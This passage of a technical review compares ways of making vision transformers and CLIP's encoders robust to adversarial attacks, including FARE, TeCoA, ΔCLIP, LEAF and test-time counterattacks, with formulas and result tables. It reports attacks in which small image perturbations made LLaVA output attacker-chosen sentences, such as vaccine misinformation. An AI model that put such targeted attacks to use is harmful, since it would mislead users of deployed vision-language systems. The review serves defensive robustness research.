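Clean pretraining accounts for even more of the gain on CIFAR-10. A ViT-S trained adversarially from random weights reached 26.17% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Starting from MAE raised this to 50.49%, and starting from MIMIR raised it to 53.18%, so about 90% of the improvement didn't require attacks during pretraining. The baseline is very weak because transformers are hard to train from scratch on small datasets. A supervised ResNet-18 with half as many weights reached 46.23% in Luo and colleagues' tests. The MIMIR experiments on CIFAR-10 also used five million synthetic images, so their results can't be compared directly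 with those of earlier label-free methods.

The tiny ViT-T gained more from the attacks, scoring 52.96% with MIMIR compared with 44.27% with MAE, perhaps because a small network has less capacity to learn robust features during fine-tuning alone. In a shorter experiment with this network, attacking the images during pretraining added 4.0 points under PGD, and the penalty added another 1.3. Ten attack steps worked no better than one. BYORL needed many steps, probably because its encoder stays frozen, whereas adversarial fine-tuning can correct MIMIR's.

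Adversarial pretraining leaves little robustness when the model is then fine-tuned only on clean images. After five epochs of such fine-tuning, MIMIR's ViT-S had 0.55% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 and 0.20% on ImageNet. Huang's group used a similar form of adversarial pretraining, also followed by clean fine-tuning, and got 8.4% accuracy under PGD at 1/255 but zero under AutoAttack.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the final performance to pretraining, because five to ten epochs of adversarial fine-tuning gave results close to those after 100. But even brief adversarial training can change every weight. Chen and colleagues also found, using image puzzles, that a good clean starting point speeds up adversarial training. The more recent *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation* (2025) starts from a large MAE and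 still uses PGD fine-tuning of the whole network as the benchmark, because it is expected to be the most robust.

A linear probe under AutoAttack would show how robust MIMIR's encoder is before fine-tuning. The same test on an MAE encoder would separate the effect of the attacks used in MIMIR's pretraining from the effect of reconstruction. Masked pretraining tends to do worse under a linear probe even on clean images, so an adversarial linear probe would be a useful second measurement.

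## How are CLIP's image encoders made robust?

MIMIR prepares a vision transformer for adversarial training on one labelled task. CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI, can classify images for tasks it wasn't trained on, so a robust version has to resist attacks on those tasks too. Fine-tuning CLIP without labels takes little compute. It makes CLIP about as robust on new tasks as fine-tuning with labels does, and reduces clean accuracy less. A larger network trained on attacked images from the start is more than twice as robust, but no experiment has compared the two approaches at equal compute.

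### One encoder behind many systems

CLIP consists of an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, which turn images and sentences into vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images with captions, using a contrastive loss that pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from other captions. To classify an image $x$, a program writes a sentence $t_k$ for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the class

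$$\arg\max_k\;\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big).$$

This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training images for the new classes.

Many vision-language models, which describe images and answer questions about them, also contain CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo each connect it to a different language model. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, showed that sharing this encoder lets attacks on one model work on another. They perturbed photographs by up to 4/255 to make LLaVA describe them wrongly, then gave the same images to OpenFlamingo. OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score, which measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100, fell from about 80 to 8 on the COCO dataset. Images made to fool OpenFlamingo also lowered LLaVA's score, from about 116 to 26.

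Attackers can even choose the model's answer. With image perturbations of 2/255, LLaVA output a sentence the attackers had chosen in all 150 attempts. The sentences included a false claim about vaccines and an instruction to visit a website.

### TeCoA trains with class names

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA). It is supervised adversarial training in which the vectors of the class sentences serve as a fixed classifier. For an image with label $y$, PGD looks for a perturbed copy $z$ that raises

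$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))\big)},$$

and training changes the image encoder to lower it. Over ImageNet and 15 other datasets, TeCoA raised CLIP's robust accuracy by more than 31 points on average. The encoder therefore resists some attacks on classes that were not part of its fine-tuning.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two problems with TeCoA's loss. It compares images only with the class names of the fine-tuning dataset, normally ImageNet, so training can distort features that other tasks need, such as those that distinguish two models of car. It also ignores the length of the feature vector, because it depends only on cosines, which stay the same if $\phi(z)$ is doubled. LLaVA uses the vector without normalizing its length, so a change that doesn't affect the loss can still disturb LLaVA.

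### FARE keeps the original features

Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), needs no labels or text. It freezes a copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, and trains a second copy to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Like DeACL, FARE uses a clean teacher's features as targets. The unperturbed image is one of the candidates for $z$, so a low loss also keeps the features of clean images close to the original ones. The squared distance depends on both the length and direction of the vectors, which removes TeCoA's second problem.

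FARE's theorem shows that keeping the image features close also preserves zero-shot classification. For any sentence $t$,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\min\Big(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|},\frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|}\Big)\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\| .$$

A short argument gives this bound. Write $u$ and $v$ for the two feature vectors. Their cosines with the same sentence can differ by at most the distance between $u$ and $v$ after scaling both to length one, and

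$$\Big\|\frac{u}{\|u\|}-\frac{v}{\|v\|}\Big\|\le\frac{\|u-v\|}{\|u\|}+\frac{\big|\|v\|-\|u\|\big|}{\|u\|}\le\frac{2\|u-v\|}{\|u\|}.$$

Swapping $u$ and $v$ gives the other half of the minimum.

The theorem concerns clean images, but its argument holds for any two vectors, so it also applies to the distance that FARE's loss measures, between an attacked image's features and the original features of the clean image. If no attack moves the features by more than 5% of the original vector's length, no cosine changes by more than 0.1. That is still a large change for CLIP, which typically divides cosines by a temperature of 0.01 before turning them into probabilities. At that temperature, a cosine difference of 0.01 between two classes makes one 2.7 times as likely as the other. The theorem is thus a reason to expect the method to work, but the encoder's actual robustness has to be measured experimentally.

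Because the fine-tuned encoder produces nearly the same features for clean images as the original, it can replace the encoder in a trained LLaVA without retraining anything else. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP for two passes over ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image, which took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP.

### What do ImageNet's labels add?

Perturbation budgets vary in this literature. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) uses a two-step attack at 1/255, following TeCoA, and a ten-step attack at 2/255, following FARE. Both budgets are too small to compare with the 8/255 used on CIFAR-10 in earlier sections.

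Schlarmann and colleagues used each method to fine-tune a ViT-L/14 network on ImageNet, then tested the resulting models with two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last three columns are averages over 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
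| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

When both training and testing use a perturbation budget of 4/255, TeCoA, which trains with ImageNet labels, has 11 points higher robust accuracy on ImageNet than FARE, which trains without labels. On the other datasets, labels don't improve robust accuracy at that budget, and TeCoA's clean accuracy is about seven points lower than FARE's.

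FARE's half-point lead on the other datasets at 4/255 comes entirely from PCAM, a collection of microscope images with two classes, and isn't evidence that FARE is more robust. FARE has 50.0% accuracy on clean PCAM images and 50.2% under attack, about what a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, both methods average about 31%.

Both methods reduce clean accuracy, by amounts that vary with the dataset and method. After training at 4/255, accuracy on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, fell from 77.9% to 63.8% with FARE and to 37.9% with TeCoA. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, it fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE and to 22.5% with TeCoA. Training with a smaller budget preserves more clean accuracy, but it leaves FARE 6.5 points less robust than TeCoA to attacks at 4/255.

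The choice of fine-tuning data also matters. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) fine-tuned a smaller CLIP network with TeCoA on TinyImageNet, using a perturbation budget of 1/255. Clean accuracy rose from 57.64% to 70.86% on TinyImageNet but fell from 61.51% to 40.25% on average over 16 other datasets. Robust accuracy was 48.64% on TinyImageNet and 26.54% on the others. They conclude that the encoder overfits to its fine-tuning dataset.

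Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, also warn of overfitting. Their method, PMG-AFT, adds two terms to TeCoA's loss that use the original CLIP as a guide. In Xing and colleagues' test on the 16 datasets, PMG-AFT averaged 42.30% clean accuracy and 28.76% robust accuracy, each about two points higher than TeCoA.

FARE kept more clean accuracy in the same test, 51.02%, but its robust accuracy was only 20.00%. Its clean accuracy on TinyImageNet rose by 16 points, which is hard to explain because the method uses no labels and tries to reproduce the original features. In Schlarmann and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy on the fine-tuning dataset fell slightly, as one would expect. The retrained version may therefore differ from the published method.

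### Adversarial training from the start

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, argue that ImageNet is too narrow for fine-tuning a model with such general uses. They trained a new encoder, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the beginning. Their data came from DataComp-1B, a very large collection of images and captions from the web. Training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(x+\delta,\,y),$$

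where $\theta$ is the image encoder's weights and $y$ is now a caption. The attack makes an image match the captions of unrelated images, and training restores the correct match. Captions thus take the place of class labels. Half of them are the original web captions and half are synthetic.

The team first trained the text encoder on clean data and froze it. They then trained the image encoder in three stages, each with larger images and more attack steps than the last.

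| Stage | Image size in pixels | Images processed | PGD steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 5.12 billion | 2 | 4/255 |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 512 million | 3 | 4/255 |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 128 million | 4 | 8/255 |

Training took about a week on a large cluster of TPUs. The loss also included a term for generating captions, which had improved both clean and robust accuracy in early experiments.

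The next table gives Wang and colleagues' zero-shot results in percent, again with two of AutoAttack's attacks. They used 1,000 images per dataset for the robust figures, but not the same ones as Schlarmann and colleagues, so the numbers differ slightly from those above. The last two columns are averages over nine datasets, including CIFAR-10, Stanford Cars and EuroSAT.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Nine others, clean | Nine others, 4/255 |
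|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6 | 0.0 | 72.7 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 74.9 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 23.3 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.8 | 35.4 | 56.6 | 23.8 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 60.0 | 73.0 | 56.3 |

On the nine other datasets, ΔCLIP matches the original CLIP's clean accuracy and has more than twice the robust accuracy of the fine-tuned encoders. Its lead is largest on Stanford Cars, where its accuracy under attack is 88.0% and FARE's is 12.7%. But web-scale data evidently doesn't protect every kind of image, because ΔCLIP does badly on EuroSAT's satellite images. Its accuracy there is 37.8% on clean images and 5.0% under attack, while FARE's is 11.1% under attack.

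### Captioning and question answering

Wang and colleagues also tested the encoders inside LLaVA. The COCO columns show CIDEr scores for captions, and the VQAv2 columns show percentage accuracy on questions about photographs. TeCoA and FARE are the versions trained at 4/255.

| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
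| Original CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 61.8 | 31.3 | 22.4 |
| FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| ΔCLIP, with attacks in LLaVA's training | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

FARE produces better captions than TeCoA, with or without an attack. On question answering, the two perform about equally under attack, and FARE's advantage is again in clean accuracy.

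For the last row, Wang and colleagues also attacked images at 8/255 while training LLaVA to follow instructions. The attack is designed to make LLaVA predict the wrong next word of an answer. This training gained 11 points on VQAv2 at 8/255 but lost five points on clean images. The same procedure failed completely with the original CLIP encoder, so it seems to need an encoder that is already robust.

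ΔCLIP is less convenient than FARE for someone who already has a vision-language model. Its features come from a separate training run and need not match the original CLIP's, so the language model must first learn to use them. Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA with ΔCLIP as its image encoder.

A robust encoder also stops attackers from dictating LLaVA's answers when the perturbation budget is small. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA with TeCoA or FARE encoders trained at 4/255, and all 150 attempts at 4/255 failed, even with 10,000 attack steps. At 16/255, Wang and colleagues succeeded in 65% of attempts against FARE, 27% against TeCoA and 3% against the model in the last row of the table.

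TeCoA's lower figure may arise because LLaVA's output depends less on the image, which gives an attacker less control but also makes the captions less useful. At 4/255, captions from the TeCoA model matched the photographs worse than those from any other robust model, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model partly ignores the image. TeCoA also made LLaVA more likely to report objects that weren't in a photograph. On POPE, a test of such errors, Schlarmann and colleagues measured scores of 72.2 with TeCoA, 76.3 with FARE and 84.5 with the original CLIP, where higher is better.

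### Does pretraining beat fine-tuning at equal compute?

ΔCLIP's lead doesn't show that adversarial pretraining is better than fine-tuning. Its network is larger than the ViT-L/14 used for TeCoA and FARE, it processes images at a higher resolution, and its last training stage uses twice their perturbation budget. Most importantly, it was adversarially trained on billions of varied web images, while the adversarial stage of TeCoA and FARE used only ImageNet.

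Starting from a downloaded CLIP, FARE takes roughly 1/500 as much compute as ΔCLIP, not counting the compute used to train the original CLIP. One PGD step takes about as much compute as one ordinary training step, so each counts as one pass through the encoder. FARE goes through 1.28 million images twice, running ten attack steps and one training step on each image each time, for a total of about 28 million passes. ΔCLIP's three stages come to about 7 billion passes after adjusting for image size, through a network about twice as large.

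But FARE requires the original CLIP, which was trained with 32 passes over 400 million images, or 12.8 billion images processed in all. A developer starting from scratch would need computation of a similar order of magnitude for either approach, and ΔCLIP would do better on most of these tests. This estimate leaves out training the text encoders, including the extra clean training run for ΔCLIP's text encoder.

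A fair experiment would train two networks with the same architecture, web images and total computation. One would train on attacked images throughout, as ΔCLIP does. The other would train on clean images first and then use the remaining computation for FARE, which can use the same web images because it needs no labels. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, extended FARE to ViT-H/14, ΔCLIP's architecture, and found that it remained effective. But they used a budget of 2/255, so their results don't settle the comparison.

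### Making the text encoder robust

An attacker may also change the text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues apply FARE's idea to CLIP's text encoder in a method called LEAF. If $S$ is a sentence and $S'$ an altered copy, they minimise

$$\max_{S'\,:\,d_{\text{Lev}}(S,S')\le k}\big\|\psi(S')-\psi_{\text{org}}(S)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The Levenshtein distance $d_{\text{Lev}}$ is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sentence into the other. Training uses $k=1$, a single change.

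PGD doesn't work directly on text because characters don't change in small steps. LEAF instead tries a space at 50 random positions in the sentence and keeps the position that moves the features furthest. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one. Attacking 128 sentences took 3.2 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for Charmer, an earlier and more thorough attack. Training with either attack gave about the same robustness.

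LEAF raised accuracy on AG-News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, from 44.5% to 63.3% when one character was changed. Training on random changes instead of chosen ones gave about half of this gain. The attack has to avoid changing a sentence's meaning, since changing one letter can turn one word into another. When LEAF's training allowed such changes, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore exclude changes that create new English words, which nearly removes this loss.

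CLIP's image and text encoders can be trained separately and then combined, because each stays close to its original version. Only the combination resisted attacks on both images and text.

### Defences that leave the encoder unchanged

*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, distinguishes defences that train the model beforehand from those that adapt it during testing and those that leave its weights alone. Xing and colleagues' test-time counterattacks leave the weights alone. They found that adding a little random noise to an adversarial image moves its CLIP features less than the same noise moves those of a clean image. Their program adds noise $n$ to each incoming image and computes

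$$\tau=\frac{\|\phi(x+n)-\phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|}.$$

If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, the program treats the image as clean and stops. Otherwise it runs a few PGD steps that move the features as far as possible from their current position, within a budget of 4/255. These steps use the untargeted attack from label-free training to undo the original attack.

On average across 16 datasets, counterattacks raised CLIP's accuracy under ten-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 1/255 from 2.70% to 39.17%, while clean accuracy fell by less than two points. TeCoA reached 26.54% in the same test. At 4/255, counterattacks reached 20.63%, compared with 10.03% for TeCoA retrained at that budget. Counterattacks had to be stronger at 4/255, which lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.69% to 34.00%.

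The comparison favours counterattacks because the two attackers know different things. TeCoA's attacker can use the gradients of the complete defended model. The attacker facing counterattacks knows CLIP's weights but not that the program will alter the image again. An informed attacker would search for an image $x'$ that CLIP still misclassifies after the counterattack $\delta^*$:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(\phi(x'+\delta^*(x')),\,y\big).$$

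Xing and colleagues describe how to approximate this attack but don't report accuracy under it, which is the most important test of their advice to use adversarial fine-tuning sparingly.

The results in *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) show the problem more clearly. The defence compares an image's features with those of five flipped or rotated copies and, if the differences all point in a similar direction, uses that direction to correct the features. Its accuracy was 91.80% on CIFAR-10 images attacked at 4/255 but only 79.39% on clean ones. On Country211, where the task is to name the country in which a photograph was taken, its accuracy was 65.55% under attack and 16.45% without.

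True robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, because an attacker can leave the image unchanged. In these tests, the attack must have helped the classifier. PGD uses the correct label to push features away from the correct class, so the push contains information about the label, and a defence that reverses the push can recover the label. Su and Balogh acknowledge that ATAC exploits this flaw in untargeted attacks. They report that it still outperforms other test-time defences when the attack lacks the flaw, and describe its robustness to informed attackers as "nontrivial".

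Among more recent test-time defences, *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) proposes a variant of counterattacks but warns that existing test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed to get around them. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) uses several views of an image to guide the counterattack. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that existing test-time defences become much less effective as attacks get stronger. It adjusts the correction for each image based on how much more its features move under strong noise than under weak noise, and uses how stable its predictions are to help decide whether to correct the image at all. An attacker who knows the defence could include both measurements in the attack's loss, so these defences need the same test as counterattacks.
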